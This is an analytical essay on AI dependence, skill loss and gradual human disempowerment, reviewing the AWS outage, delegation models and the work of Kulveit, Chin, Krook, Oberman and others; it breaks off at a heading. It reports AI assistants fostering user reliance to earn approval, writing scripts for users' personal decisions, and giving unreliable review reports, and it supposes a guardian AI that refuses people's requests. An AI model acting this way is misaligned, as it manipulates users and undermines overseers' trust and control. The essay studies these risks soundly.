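An outage forces people to do without a system. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents computing power to much of the internet, disrupted many services, including Snapchat, several British banks and the British tax authority's website.

According to Amazon's published account, the trouble began in software that automatically updates the internet address of a database service in Virginia. Two copies of a program, one running far behind the other, were working on the same record and together left it blank. The software could not repair the record, so engineers restored it by hand, and the database recovered a little under three hours after the failure began. By then a second system, which manages the physical servers, was too far behind to catch up.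 The engineers had no established procedure for recovering it, and customers had trouble starting new servers until some 14 hours after the first fault. Amazon then switched off the address software worldwide until it could correct the flaw.

The software that failed was ordinary automation, not AI, but the case is still a good test of whether people can take work back. Amazon could do so because its engineers knew what the record should contain and had the access to change it. Its customers mostly had to wait, because although they were free to leave Amazon, a bank can't move its systems to another provider in a morning. If a benefits office kept its case files in the same cloud as its drafting software, it would lose access to both in such an outage, and even referees who remembered how to write a ruling wouldn't have the files they needed to write it.

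An outage only partly tests whether an organisation can do without AI, because everyone expects the service to return. Waiting out a one-day outage is often sensible, and an organisation can do that even if it couldn't do the work itself for a year.

### The enrichment paradox

The most detailed attempt to say when skill loss becomes irreversible is Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, by three electrical engineers at a South Korean university. Their model has two quantities that change over time. H is human skill, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, also from 0 to 1. A third number, K, is the AI's capability on the same scale as H and stays fixed. The first equation gives the rate at which skill changes:

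dH/dt = a(H + e)(1 − H)(1 − D) − bHD

The part before the minus sign describes learning. People learn at a rate a, but only from the tasks they still do themselves, which are a share 1 − D of the total. They learn slowly when they know little, because skill builds on skill, and slowly again as they approach mastery. The constant e, set at 0.01, lets a complete novice make some progress. The part after the minus sign describes forgetting, which happens at a rate b and increases with delegation.

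The second equation gives the rate at which delegation changes. If everyone delegates the same share, it can be written as:

dD/dt = D(1 − D)[g(K − H) + pD]

People delegate more if the AI is better than they are, and g measures how strongly they respond to the difference. They also delegate more if others do, and p measures this social pressure. The factor D(1 − D) makes delegation change slowly when hardly anyone delegates or nearly everyone does.

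The equations form a loop in which people who delegate practise less and lose skill, so the AI's advantage over them grows and they delegate more.

With the paper's baseline values (a = 0.05, b = 0.03, and g and p both 0.5), people at 80% of full skill start losing skill once they delegate more than about a quarter of their work. Because g and p are equal, delegation (D) grows whenever skill (H) is less than K + D. If K is 0.9 and people start with a skill of 0.8 and delegate a tenth of their work, K + D is already 1. H can't exceed 1, so delegation keeps growing until they do nothing themselves and have no skill left. With the same AI, if people start with a skill of 0.95 and delegate only 2% of their work, H exceeds K + D, so delegation shrinks and they end up fully skilled.

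Park and colleagues looked for a threshold by simulating groups of 100 people with some random variation. Skill started at about 0.8 and delegation at about 0.1. Average skill ended above 0.8 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 when K was 0.85, 0.16 when K was 0.90, and 0.05 when K was 0.95. They put the threshold near 0.85, where skill falls most steeply as K rises. The model's name comes from ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilise the balance between predators and prey.

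The two populations show that the threshold depends partly on that starting point. In the equations without random variation, full skill without delegation remains stable for any K below 1. The claim that a slightly better AI could cause a sudden collapse therefore applies to people who have already begun to delegate and whose skill is incomplete.

### Testing the model

To compare K with real AI systems, Park and colleagues divide a model's score by an expert's score on four tests, covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. GPT-3.5 scored 0.57 and GPT-4 scored 0.86, so by this measure AI crossed the threshold when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. A less generous estimate of GPT-4's bar exam result would lower its score to 0.83, but GPT-4o scored 0.94 a year later. At 0.94, the simulation predicts a near-total collapse of skill. Yet the only direct evidence of lost skill that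 the clinical review found was a relative fall of about 21% in one study, and that fall may have other explanations.

Defenders of the model could reply that a collapse takes time. Each simulation ran for 200 steps, but the paper doesn't specify how long a step is, so the prediction can't yet be shown to be wrong. If a step is a week, the collapse should be nearly complete by now, but if it is a year, nobody alive today will see it finish. The measure of K is also doubtful, because a system can pass a medical exam without being able to do most of a doctor's job. The paper acknowledges that benchmarks may overstate real competence.

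The evidence used to set the forgetting rate, b, is thin. For each of four fields, Park and colleagues chose b so that the model would reproduce a single observed decline. In the Polish study, a fall of 21% over 12 weeks gives b = −ln(0.79)/12, or about 0.02 per week. The paper concedes that such a fit can't fail, because it adjusts one number to match one other. For pilots, the paper cites *Thoughts in Flight* for the claim that 38% failed basic tasks. It treats this as a 38% loss of skill over 20 years, though nobody had tested those pilots 20 years earlier.

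The Polish fit also leaves out learning. It assumes continuous use of AI, but the doctors did 648 of their 1,382 later colonoscopies without it, so they were practising nearly half the time. The paper's procedure for these fits sets the learning rate at 1. With that rate, the fitted b and the doctors' actual mix of work in the full first equation, skill settles at 96% to 98% of its maximum, so the model would predict a loss of 2% to 4%, not 21%.

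The paper's main empirical test uses maths scores from PISA, the OECD's international school tests, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. With three adjustable numbers, the first equation accounts for about 95% of the variation in scores, which is impressive for so simple a model. The researchers had no data on AI use, and ChatGPT appeared only after the last of these tests, so they used the share of people with internet access as a proxy for delegation. The fit also doesn't involve K or the second equation, so it can't support a threshold in AI capability. Even if scores fell more where internet access grew, the internet could have affected pupils in many ways, and Park and colleagues do not claim to have shown that it caused the decline.

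The prediction that matters most here is that lost skill hardly ever comes back. The paper claims that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. If people stop delegating altogether, D is 0 and the first equation reduces to

dH/dt = a(H + e)(1 − H)

Solving this for the time it takes to get from no skill to half of full skill gives

t = [1/(1 + e)] × ln[(0.5 + e)/(0.5e)]/a

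With e at 0.01, this is about 4.6/a. Everything then depends on the learning rate, for which the paper uses three different values:

| Learning rate a | Where the paper uses it | Time from no skill to half skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fits to the four fields | 4.6 units |
| 0.05 | Baseline for the simulations | 92 units |
| 0.013 | Fit to school test scores | About 350 units |

If the unit is a week, 92 units is less than two years. The paper's supplement gives about 2,000 units for the same recovery, which equals 1/(a × e). That figure would be right only if people kept learning at a novice's pace, but under the equation they learn faster as they improve. Elsewhere the paper gives a recovery time of about 78 units. Making e ten times larger would only halve the recovery time, so slow recovery in this model depends mainly on a low value of a, and nobody has measured a for the skills in question.

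The loop between delegation and skill remains plausible despite this evidence, and could well operate in some occupations. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model, and call for trials that vary people's access to AI and track their skills. The Norwegian study is close to such a trial, and it found no lasting loss of skill.

### Keeping a way back, and paying for it

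In the model, the remedy is regular practice without AI. In simulations with K at 0.9, skill ended at 0.16 when practice was left to chance, 0.31 when people had to do a fifth of their tasks without AI, and 0.53 when they had to do two fifths. Park and colleagues say that requiring a fifth preserves 92% more skill, which is true but makes the result sound better than it is, since 0.31 is less than a third of full competence. The exact figures deserve little weight given the model's other problems. Aviation offers a better precedent, since the American regulator has for years recommended that airline pilots do more manual flying.

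In the benefits office, a referee settles five appeals a day with the software and two without it. If she works unaided one day a week, she settles 22 a week instead of 25, and the office needs 46 referees instead of 40 to handle its 1,000 weekly appeals. That is a moderate increase in staff for keeping their skills, but it doesn't give the office enough capacity to do without the software. If the software failed, the 46 referees could settle only 460 appeals a week, even with their skills intact.

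Practising without AI may also harm other people. In the Polish centres, after AI arrived, doctors found adenomas in about three more patients per hundred on days with AI than on days without it. If that difference is real, some patients would miss early treatment so that their doctors could keep their skills. Pilots avoid this problem by training in simulators, and referees could practise on closed appeals. The exercises should cover the skills that fade first, so a pilot needs to practise navigating without a map display as well as landing by hand, and a referee needs to practise weighing conflicting testimony as well as filling in a template.

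Newcomers need a different remedy because they have yet to learn the skill. An agency could make them write rulings unaided for their first year, or give them software that asks questions and offers hints, like the version that did little harm to the Turkish pupils. Either would make them slower at first. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy's *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* sets out what doctors should be able to do before they adopt AI and how they should maintain their competence afterwards.

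Keeping enough staff to take over all the work is the most expensive remedy. An office that kept all 100 referees would save nothing on salaries by using the software, though it might get better or quicker rulings. A full backup staff may be worth the money in emergency dispatch, where a delay of minutes can kill. The benefits office could instead move some of its former referees to other work and retrain them briefly each year so it could call them back. It could also decide in advance whose appeals to hear first if it could manage only half of them, perhaps starting with people who have no other income.

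Finally, an agency has to test its fallback, because a plan can look complete until somebody needs a step that nobody wrote down, as Amazon's engineers discovered. The office could begin by switching off the software for one team for a day. This would show whether the referees could open the files and find the law without it, but the team could pass by leaving difficult appeals until the next morning. A four-week trial would make that much harder. In that time, a team of five would settle about 200 appeals instead of its usual 500, and the other teams would have to take on the remaining 300 or let those claimants wait.

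## Can a society be AI-driven if people head all its institutions?

A benefits office can switch off its software for a month to find out whether it could manage without it, but nobody can test an economy that way. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could keep the top posts in business and government and still lose their influence over both, perhaps permanently, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

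### Why institutions serve people

Most large institutions give people at least some of what they want, and Kulveit and colleagues offer two reasons why. One is that people steer institutions on purpose, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions can't function without people. An army needs soldiers, and a tax office needs clerks and taxpayers, so those in charge have to keep enough people alive, able and willing to take part. Kulveit and colleagues suspect the second reason matters more, and say it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

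From there, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions serve people partly because people steer them and partly because they need human labour and thought.
2. AI will be able to do more and more of this work, and competition will push institutions to use it.
3. An institution that needs people less has less reason to serve them. People also find it harder to steer, since strikes and purchases lose their force when the institution can do without the strikers and the customers.
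4. The economy, culture and the state influence one another, so a failure in one tends to spread to the others.
5. People end up disempowered, which means that they can no longer command resources or influence outcomes to any meaningful extent.

Unlike the drift argument that Bill Joy quoted, in which people come to need machines, this argument is about institutions that stop needing people. Keeping old skills alive is therefore not a complete answer to it. A country might have thousands of referees who could still write a ruling unaided, but no institution with any reason to employ them.

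Institutions do not always serve the people they need. Planters in the American South depended on enslaved people for nearly everything they sold, but this dependence did not make them respect those people's wishes. Usefulness gives people power only if they can withhold what others need from them. Otherwise it secures little more than survival, as it did for enslaved people, whom planters had to keep alive to work. Kulveit and colleagues accept that past institutions have done abhorrent things, but argue that even the worst of them relied on people, which left people some influence and caused the institutions to collapse eventually if they failed to meet basic human needs. AI could remove this limit on how badly institutions can treat people.

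### Wages, ideas and taxes

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received around 60% of national income for over a century. People earn most of their money by working and spend it on things they want, so firms make those things. If AI does the work, wages stop, and so does much of the spending unless somebody redistributes the profits.

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms to make this change even if nobody likes where it leads, because less cautious rivals put pressure on them. The law also requires employers to pay workers a minimum wage, meet safety standards and make social contributions, while AI brings few comparable costs. Students who expect software to take over bookkeeping have little reason to learn it, so firms have fewer bookkeepers to hire even before the software is good enough to replace them.

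Falling wages could be a late warning that workers are losing their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified scenario in which wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do every task. In such a future, workers would be doing better than ever shortly before they lost that power.

People could lose influence in two ways. In relative disempowerment, they stay rich or become richer but control a shrinking share of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose people command 90 units of an economy of 100, and a generation later they command 200 units of an economy of 2,000. They are more than twice as rich, but their share has fallen from 90% to 10%, and most firms now work for other customers, such as automated companies that want more data centres.

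A relative loss can become an absolute loss when supply can't grow. If every buyer in this example spends the same proportion of income on land, people who could once afford 90% of the land can now afford only 10%, however cheap films and medical advice have become. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI operations might outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.

People could avoid this if they owned the AI and lived on its profits. Kulveit and colleagues cite a reply by Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners began the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The landowners' decline is a good example of relative disempowerment, but many of their families stayed rich for generations, which makes it a poor example of absolute disempowerment.

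The argument about culture is that ideas have spread from person to person, so an idea that ruined the communities that adopted it tended to disappear with them, which limited the harm it could do. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, recommended and responded to much of the material in circulation. In early 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody and hostile personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the texts became training data for later models. Other companies' models now adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, and the example shows only that machines can help preserve a piece of culture. Nobody has yet documented a seriously harmful idea that spreads mainly among machines, so this is the most speculative part of the case.

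Relative disempowerment in culture might look like a golden age. Kulveit and colleagues compare it to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, even though the peoples themselves remain marginal in the countries around them.

Kulveit and colleagues fear that a government funded by taxes on AI profits would behave more like a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens. Rulers of rentier states can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and have less reason to listen to anyone else. Rulers who needed taxpayers, skilled workers and willing soldiers, by contrast, had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

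Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil wealth to make them less democratic. Earlier institutions seem to matter a great deal, which is encouraging for countries that already hold free elections. But oil replaces only taxes, whereas AI could also replace the clerks and police who might refuse an order, and could help a government break up protests before they grow.

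### Sovereign in name

In the milder version of this future, elections continue and politicians still make the decisions, but they ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Oversight boards still meet, but they need more AI to understand what they are overseeing. Crime may be lower and public services better. Kulveit and colleagues describe the citizens of such a state as sovereign only "nominally", because the state's important decisions have little to do with what citizens or even their politicians want.

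Suppose a prime minister who reads every briefing carefully wants to keep human caseworkers in the benefits office. A neighbouring country has automated its benefits office and used the savings to cut taxes. Companies are moving there, and her opponents promise the same policy. She has the authority to refuse to automate and may well use it, but she will probably lose the next election to someone who will automate. Kulveit and colleagues expect that, at every level, those who resist such pressure will eventually lose their places to those who don't.

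Competition has always limited what leaders can do, and it once forced mill owners to install steam engines. But AI, unlike steam or electricity, produces judgements. If competition forces governments to use AI advice, and that advice determines most of the important outcomes, the society is AI-driven under the working definition, even if every minister is human and diligent.

The economy, culture and the state may not correct one another. If the state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem instead of solving it. Citizens would depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for its revenue. By Emerson's equation, both changes would give the state more power over citizens. Harm can also spread between institutions in either direction, as when the tobacco industry used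 its money for decades to influence both laws and public attitudes.

This shows only that a remedy can backfire. A parliament might tax AI companies heavily and stay answerable to voters, as Norway's does while taxing oil companies. Kulveit and colleagues' claim that the loss would be permanent depends on how strong the corrections would be compared with the pressures, but they don't estimate this.

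### What being in control requires

Chin and colleagues, who define control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, exclude any result that is a foregone conclusion. Everyone wants the sun to rise tomorrow and it will, but nobody controls the sunrise. They list four requirements:

- **Goal-setting.** Whoever is in control must be able to choose goals, and to drop or replace them when they fail.
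- **A control loop.** There must be a working cycle of noticing what is happening, deciding what to do about it, and acting.
- **Enough capacity.** The available responses must match the disturbances. A heater that can't cope with a blizzard doesn't control the temperature of a room, however good its thermostat.
- **Aligned parts.** Where the work has several parts, their goals must fit together sufficiently. A delivery company needs drivers who intend to arrive on time, but it doesn't matter to the company if they also want to learn the guitar.

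Humanity has occasionally exercised control, even though it has no central authority, no agreed objectives and no control loop that anyone designed. For example, scientists noticed that certain industrial gases were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, the bans worked, and the layer is gradually recovering.

AI could weaken each requirement. Humanity's goals mostly emerge as people and organisations argue with and imitate one another, so they depend heavily on how organisations choose their own goals. Chin and colleagues note that companies increasingly adopt strategic plans drafted by AI, which tend to favour easily measured things such as revenue or market share. An organisation's stated aims can then move away from what its members value, even if no single decision is clearly wrong. A few people openly argue that AI should succeed humanity.

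The control loop is most at risk where AI moves from carrying out decisions to making them. Chin and colleagues single out war, because earlier weapons changed what armies could do, while AI may also influence what they decide to do. They concede that there is no evidence so far that AI is driving humanity towards a conflict.

Humanity has usually benefited from having many decision-makers who make different mistakes. By one estimate that Chin and colleagues cite, three companies held 88% of the market for providing language models to businesses in late 2025. If most institutions take advice from a few similar models, they may all make the same error at once, and none will be well placed to correct the others.

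The last requirement, alignment, is at risk because AI now selects much of what people read. Chin and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on its algorithmic feed made users' political attitudes more conservative, and the change persisted after they returned to a chronological feed. This is good evidence that a ranking system can shift opinions in a direction its users did not choose. The experiment does not establish whether such a system can shift the goals of a whole society, in which people also talk to their neighbours and read other things.

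Chin and colleagues treat control as relative to a level, so someone can have it at one level and lack it at another, and losing it at a lower level can be harmless. A delivery company controls which parcels go out today but not how its drivers steer, and it doesn't need to. Similarly, a parliament with automated ministries gives up control over individual payments but can still control pensions as a whole. A leader may also have control only at the lower level. For example, a prime minister may be able to decide any individual benefit case but unable to choose a welfare system with human caseworkers and expect it to last.

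It also matters which people are in control. A government that replaces its officials with software that never refuses an order takes control away from its citizens. People still head every institution, but there are only a few hundred of them, so their presence doesn't show that people in general are in control.

Chin and colleagues think nobody has ever had complete control, and they care more about whether people can recover from a failure than whether one occurs. They differ from Kulveit and colleagues partly in emphasis. If a company's AI gives bad advice and the company replaces it, control has lapsed and returned. In gradual disempowerment, each lapse would make the next one harder to repair.

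### A guardian for humanity

Kulveit and colleagues worry that institutions will stop serving people. Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, asks what would be wrong if they served people perfectly. He imagines an AI that is far more intelligent than people and always acts in humanity's best interests. It chooses better jobs, meals and partners for people than they would choose themselves. People keep asking for its advice and lose the ability to think critically and make decisions.

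Krook compares the result to a conservatorship, a legal arrangement in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who can't make them in his or her own interest. Here the whole human race would be the ward. His argument has four assumptions:

- People have autonomy, the capacity to direct their own lives, and nothing can compensate them for losing it.
- AI will become more intelligent than people at a wide range of tasks.
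- People will hand over more and more decisions, until it becomes illogical for them to decide anything themselves and get a worse result.
- Once machines make the important decisions, institutions will come to resist human ones.

The case is useful because people in it lose control without coming to harm in the ordinary sense. Nobody goes hungry, and no institution has turned against people. To explain what is missing, Krook recalls the defenders of American slavery who claimed that slaves were happy. He answers them by citing Frederick Douglass, who had escaped slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Krook concludes that nobody deprived of freedom can be truly happy.

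That conclusion is stronger than he needs, and it undermines the case. If losing control always made people miserable, a guardian that served their interests would have to give control back. Pettit's account of domination fits better, because under it even a contented slave is unfree.

There is also a tension between Krook's first and third assumptions. If nothing can make up for a loss of autonomy, it is logical to choose one's own job even if the result is slightly worse. To let an AI choose instead, people would have to overlook the value of deciding for themselves, which they could easily do. Asking an AI what to cook tonight gives up almost no autonomy and saves some trouble. The same is true every day after that, so a person could give up a great deal of autonomy without facing a choice in which the loss seemed worth resisting.

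The comparison with guardianship also leaves out the court. A California court placed the singer Britney Spears under a conservatorship in 2008. She could not end it herself, but the court, which was separate from her guardian, ended it in 2021. Humanity would have no such court unless it had kept some institution that could overrule the AI.

The definition of control that Chin and colleagues use gives a clear test for the benevolent guardian. If people decide what they want and the AI gets it for them, they are in control, just as a person who sets a thermostat is. If the AI decides what would be good for them and they happen to like it, they get what they want without controlling it, as they do with the sunrise. The two societies may look identical for years, but they differ in what would happen if people changed their minds and asked for something the AI thought was bad for them.

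### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that these scenarios are implausible because the people in them seem so passive. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues include plenty of feedback that makes the danger worse and none that slows it down. People have fought back before when new technology threatened their livelihoods. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička thinks future resistance could be stronger, because the workers AI threatens are often highly skilled and good at organising.

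Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers expect a bank to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Expecting an outcome can also prevent it. If enough people expect AI to disempower them, they may elect governments that restrict it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a case in which the expectation of a technological turning point changes society so much that it redirects the technology, possibly before the turning point arrives.

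Jedlička doubts that AI would produce the same "global and permanent" loss of influence everywhere, because laws and governments differ between countries. The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States and protects workers more strongly, while China's government tightly controls both the technology and public debate.

Jedlička disputes the claim that competition will push institutions towards AI and that the resulting failures will only spread. He is right that Kulveit and colleagues give resistance little space, but they do mention strikes, boycotts and protests, and argue that AI would weaken them. The outcome therefore depends on timing. The screenwriters' strike had force because the studios still needed their scripts, and a strike by people whose work nobody needs would lack that force. If resistance comes while institutions still depend on people, Jedlička may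 well be right, but the same resistance ten years later might achieve very little.

Differences between countries make it less likely that people everywhere will lose influence at once, and a country that kept its caseworkers could show others that it was possible. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that the countries that give AI the most power might become the strongest. A country could then keep human control of its own affairs and still lose a war or a trade dispute to one that gave AI more power.

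Jedlička shows that the future has more possible paths than the gradual scenarios suggest, but he doesn't estimate how many of them end badly. He accepts that some may end in disempowerment, and that people could permanently lose control to AI more intelligent than they are. The machine-breakers had little lasting success, and he allows that a failed revolt could strengthen the order it attacked.

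### Slow adoption and lasting control

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor deny that AI is on course to replace people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of". They expect it to change society as much as electricity did, but over decades, because building useful products from a new method takes longer than inventing it, and organisations take longer still to rearrange their work around those products. Factories took about forty years to benefit much from electric power because they had to redesign their buildings and how people worked in them. Hospitals and courts are likely to be slower, since mistakes there can do serious harm and the law restricts what they may do.

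Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to stay in charge. They think that more and more jobs will consist of directing AI, just as many workers moved into operating and supervising machines when machines took over heavy labour. Firms have a business reason to keep control, because an unpredictable system is a bad product. The evidence on human reviewers gives some reason to doubt supervision, but besides alert reviewers, Narayanan and Kapoor count on audits, automatic cut-offs and strict limits on what a system can access.

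This reply disputes the premise that AI will take over most human work and that competition rewards those who let it. If the reply is right, institutions will need people for a long time, and people will keep the power that comes with being needed. AI has become much more capable since the reply was written, but its argument is about adoption, so high test scores don't refute it. A hospital or ministry that reorganised itself around AI in two or three years and did well would count against it.

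Slow adoption would not remove the problem, however. The central premise of Kulveit and colleagues is that AI spreads far, even if slowly. Adoption over forty years would give Jedlička's strikers and legislators time to act, but would also make each year's change easier to ignore.

Control over each AI system does not guarantee control over a society. A bank may fully control its lending software, and an army its drones, while ordinary people lose influence over both institutions. Kulveit and colleagues state that their scenario could occur even if every system did just what its operator specified. Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards would stop a system from escaping its owner's control, but they would not make the owner depend on other people. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to recognise this limit, since they count inequality, concentrated power and the weakening of democracy among the most important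 risks of a normal technology.

### Did people ever have control?

The most radical reply is that humanity can't lose control because it never had any. Nobody chose the 2008 financial crisis, and climate change continues even though most governments say they want to stop it. If states and corporations are artificial agents, as Runciman holds, they were running the world long before AI. Chin and colleagues discuss a version of this view by Watson and Brezovec, who hold that people can disturb a social system from outside but can't command it, because the system responds according to its own logic. On this view, a government that believes it controls its economy is deceiving itself.

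Chin and colleagues answer that this depends on an unreasonably strict idea of control. Watson and Brezovec recommend that people observe how a system works and shape the conditions around it, and a person who does this well enough to get what she wants is in control by their definition. A shepherd with a good dog can move a flock without directing each sheep. If we don't call that control, we have no word for the difference between a shepherd who gets her flock into the pen and one whose flock escapes. Similarly, people got the outcome they wanted with the ozone agreement but have failed to stop climate change.

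The reply weakens any account in which humanity was once firmly in charge and then gives up control. But it has little effect on the main argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*, which requires only that institutions needed people, whether or not anyone was in charge. A medieval peasant had no control over his society, but his lord still had to leave him enough grain to plant the next crop. If people have always had as little deliberate control over society as Watson and Brezovec believe, they have depended even more on being useful and have more to lose if AI makes them unnecessary.

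## What tests could show that the threshold has been crossed?

If people are losing influence over their institutions, there should be signs that someone can measure. Kulveit and colleagues suggest what to look for in each of the three systems they discuss:

- In the economy, they would track AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and how much AI systems spend without supervision.
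- In culture, they would track how much widely consumed material people still create, and how common and how deep relationships between people and AI become.
- In politics, they would track the complexity of legislation (a rough sign of whether people can still follow it), the part AI plays in courts, policy and the security forces, and how well democratic procedures still influence outcomes.

They don't specify what readings would be alarming, and they list the point at which "human influence becomes critically compromised" among their questions for future research.

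These indicators also measure different things. AI's share of corporate decisions is about who decides, while the effect of elections is about whether people can still steer. It is clearer to separate six tests:

1. What share of decisions does AI make or propose?
2. What difference does AI make to outcomes?
3. Can people effectively override it?
4. Do people understand what it does?
5. Could people take the work back in practice?
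6. Do people control its aims?

The tests of share, difference and override mainly help show whether AI settles outcomes, which is what makes a society AI-driven. The tests of reversibility and control over aims mainly help show whether people are at AI's mercy.

### Five hard cases

A good test should give sensible answers in cases where the answer is already clear. Five cases are useful because each is likely to defeat some of the tests:

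- Traffic lights give orders all day and nearly everyone obeys, but nobody thinks that they rule the city.
- A constitutional monarch signs every law, but the ministers govern. A British monarch last refused to sign a bill in 1708, and even then on her ministers' advice. An official who signs whatever AI drafts is in the monarch's position, with AI in the ministers'.
- A missile warning system may stay silent for decades, but one false alarm could start a nuclear war. It has great power over a single outcome.
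- A guardian AI like Krook's gives people better lives than they would choose for themselves. Suppose it also refuses any request that it thinks would harm them. They live well but are not in control.
- A town council appoints a chatbot as mayor, puts its name on every council document, and ignores everything it writes. The chatbot has a title but no power.

### Counting decisions

AI's share of decisions is the easiest thing to measure, since an analyst only has to count how many orders, drafts or approvals come from software. By that count, traffic lights would appear to run a city, and a warning system that stayed silent would appear to have no influence. A chatbot whose name was on documents written by people would also score highly if the analyst counted by name instead of by who wrote them.

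AI can do most of the skilled work in a project while a person stays in charge. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents wrote the code and did much of the technical review. The human operator decided what went into live use and which lessons the agents would carry forward, and she kept live data out of their reach. Nothing of consequence could happen without her approval, so counting individual choices about the code would give the false impression that AI ran the project. However, her control depended on the reviewing agents' reports, some of which proved unreliable.

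An obvious repair is to give more weight to decisions that matter more. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, propose a score for how much control any person, institution or AI system has:

control = rate of decisions × average impact × reach × share that takes effect without substantive outside reversal

Reach is the number of places or processes in which a decision takes effect. On this account, effective sovereignty passes to an AI system when it scores higher than every human institution and also has some authority over irreversible decisions, critical resources or its own expansion.

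The score depends heavily on the unit of impact. Suppose a city's traffic lights change a million times a day, and each change has an impact of 1. If the warning system sounds once in 10,000 days, or about 27 years, that alarm needs an impact of 10 billion to equal all the light changes in that period. Nobody knows how many delayed journeys equal a war, so the analyst's choice of exchange rate determines which system scores higher, and at any fixed rate, enough light changes would outweigh the war.

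Shu and Wei's three boundaries avoid this problem. They would forbid AI from carrying out irreversible decisions by itself, directly controlling critical resources such as weapons, or expanding its own powers without outside approval. A warning system that could launch missiles by itself would breach the first boundary even if it never raised an alarm, while traffic lights breach none.

The boundaries work less well in the case of the monarch. An officer who authorises whatever appears on the screen still follows the rule that a person must authorise each launch. Shu and Wei prove that people remain in charge as long as the boundaries hold, but they assume that people who must authorise irreversible acts thereby control them. That assumption is in doubt when officials sign what AI proposes.

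### What would have happened otherwise?

Another test is to compare what happens with AI to what people would have decided without it. If police officers directed the traffic, most drivers would reach the same places at about the same time, so the lights make little difference. Ignoring the chatbot mayor makes no difference, whereas different ministers would produce different laws. The comparison has to be with people making the same decisions. Traffic lights make an enormous difference compared with having no traffic control, but electricity also makes an enormous difference without deciding anything.

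This comparison can go wrong when AI and people agree. Suppose a judge copies her colleague's verdict without reading the file, but would have reached the same verdict if she had read it. The copying makes no difference to the defendant, but the judge has not decided the case. We can see this by imagining that the colleague had written the opposite verdict, which the judge would also have copied.

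An analyst therefore needs to compare what people decide with and without the AI, and to compare outcomes when they change the AI's output. An agency makes the second comparison on a small scale when it plants errors in drafts. On an ordinary day, the warning system makes no difference by either comparison, so someone has to simulate an alarm to find out how much power it has.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, turns the first kind of comparison into an index for one person and an AI that can only give advice. It takes what she could have attained alone at the start and subtracts what she can expect now, given the advice and how far she relies on it. Both are valued by her original goals. The difference has three parts:

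loss = ground already lost + guarantee lost − credit for a helpful adviser

An official has lost ground if an AI adviser has already led her into a worse position. The guarantee lost is how much less she could secure from that position if the adviser gave the worst possible advice and she kept relying on it as much as she does now. The credit is how much better off she is with the actual adviser than in that worst case.

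Suppose she could have attained 100 alone. After some years of advice, her position has changed so that she could attain only 90 alone, a loss of 10. An adviser bent on harming her could hold her to 65, so the outcome she is guaranteed is lower by another 25. The actual adviser is quite good, and she can expect 88, which is 23 better than the worst case. Her total loss is 10 + 25 − 23, or 12.

Suppose that someone living under the guardian has lost no ground but relies on it for nearly everything, so that she would be left with 20 if it turned against her. It currently gives her 130, so her loss is 0 + 80 − 110, or −30. This correctly shows that her welfare is higher than it was when she was alone, but it does not reflect her dependence on the guardian's goodwill. The guarantee lost, 80, is a much better measure of the guardian's power over her. Oberman bases this part of the index on Pettit's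 view that power over someone counts even if nobody uses it.

A test at launch may also miss power that an adviser gains later. In Oberman's model, an AI rewarded for users' approval can give the most useful answer, or a slightly less useful one that makes the user more reliant on it. In one example, encouraging reliance lowers approval by 0.1 now but raises it by 0.01 in every later round, because reliant users are less critical. Future approval counts for 5% less with each round that passes. The total gain is about 0.097 over 14 later rounds, which is less than the initial loss, and about 0.102 over 15. The best strategy for earning approval therefore never encourages reliance in a 15-round conversation, but does in a 16-round one. An inspector who checked the system before launch, without knowing how long the conversations would be, could not tell whether it would encourage reliance.

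The index has serious limits. It assumes that people stay as capable on their own as they were at the start, so it doesn't account for lost skills. It also doesn't account for changes in what people want, and it covers one relationship rather than a society. Another limit is that nobody can directly observe the worst an adviser could do.

Researchers can observe how people use AI today. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found users who treated the AI as an authority, and assistants that wrote complete scripts for personal decisions involving the users' values. Some users appeared to follow these scripts word for word. In user feedback data, potentially disempowering conversations became more common over time, but the study could not establish why. These conversations are evidence of deference, but they don't show what the users would have done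 without the AI.

### Refusing and understanding

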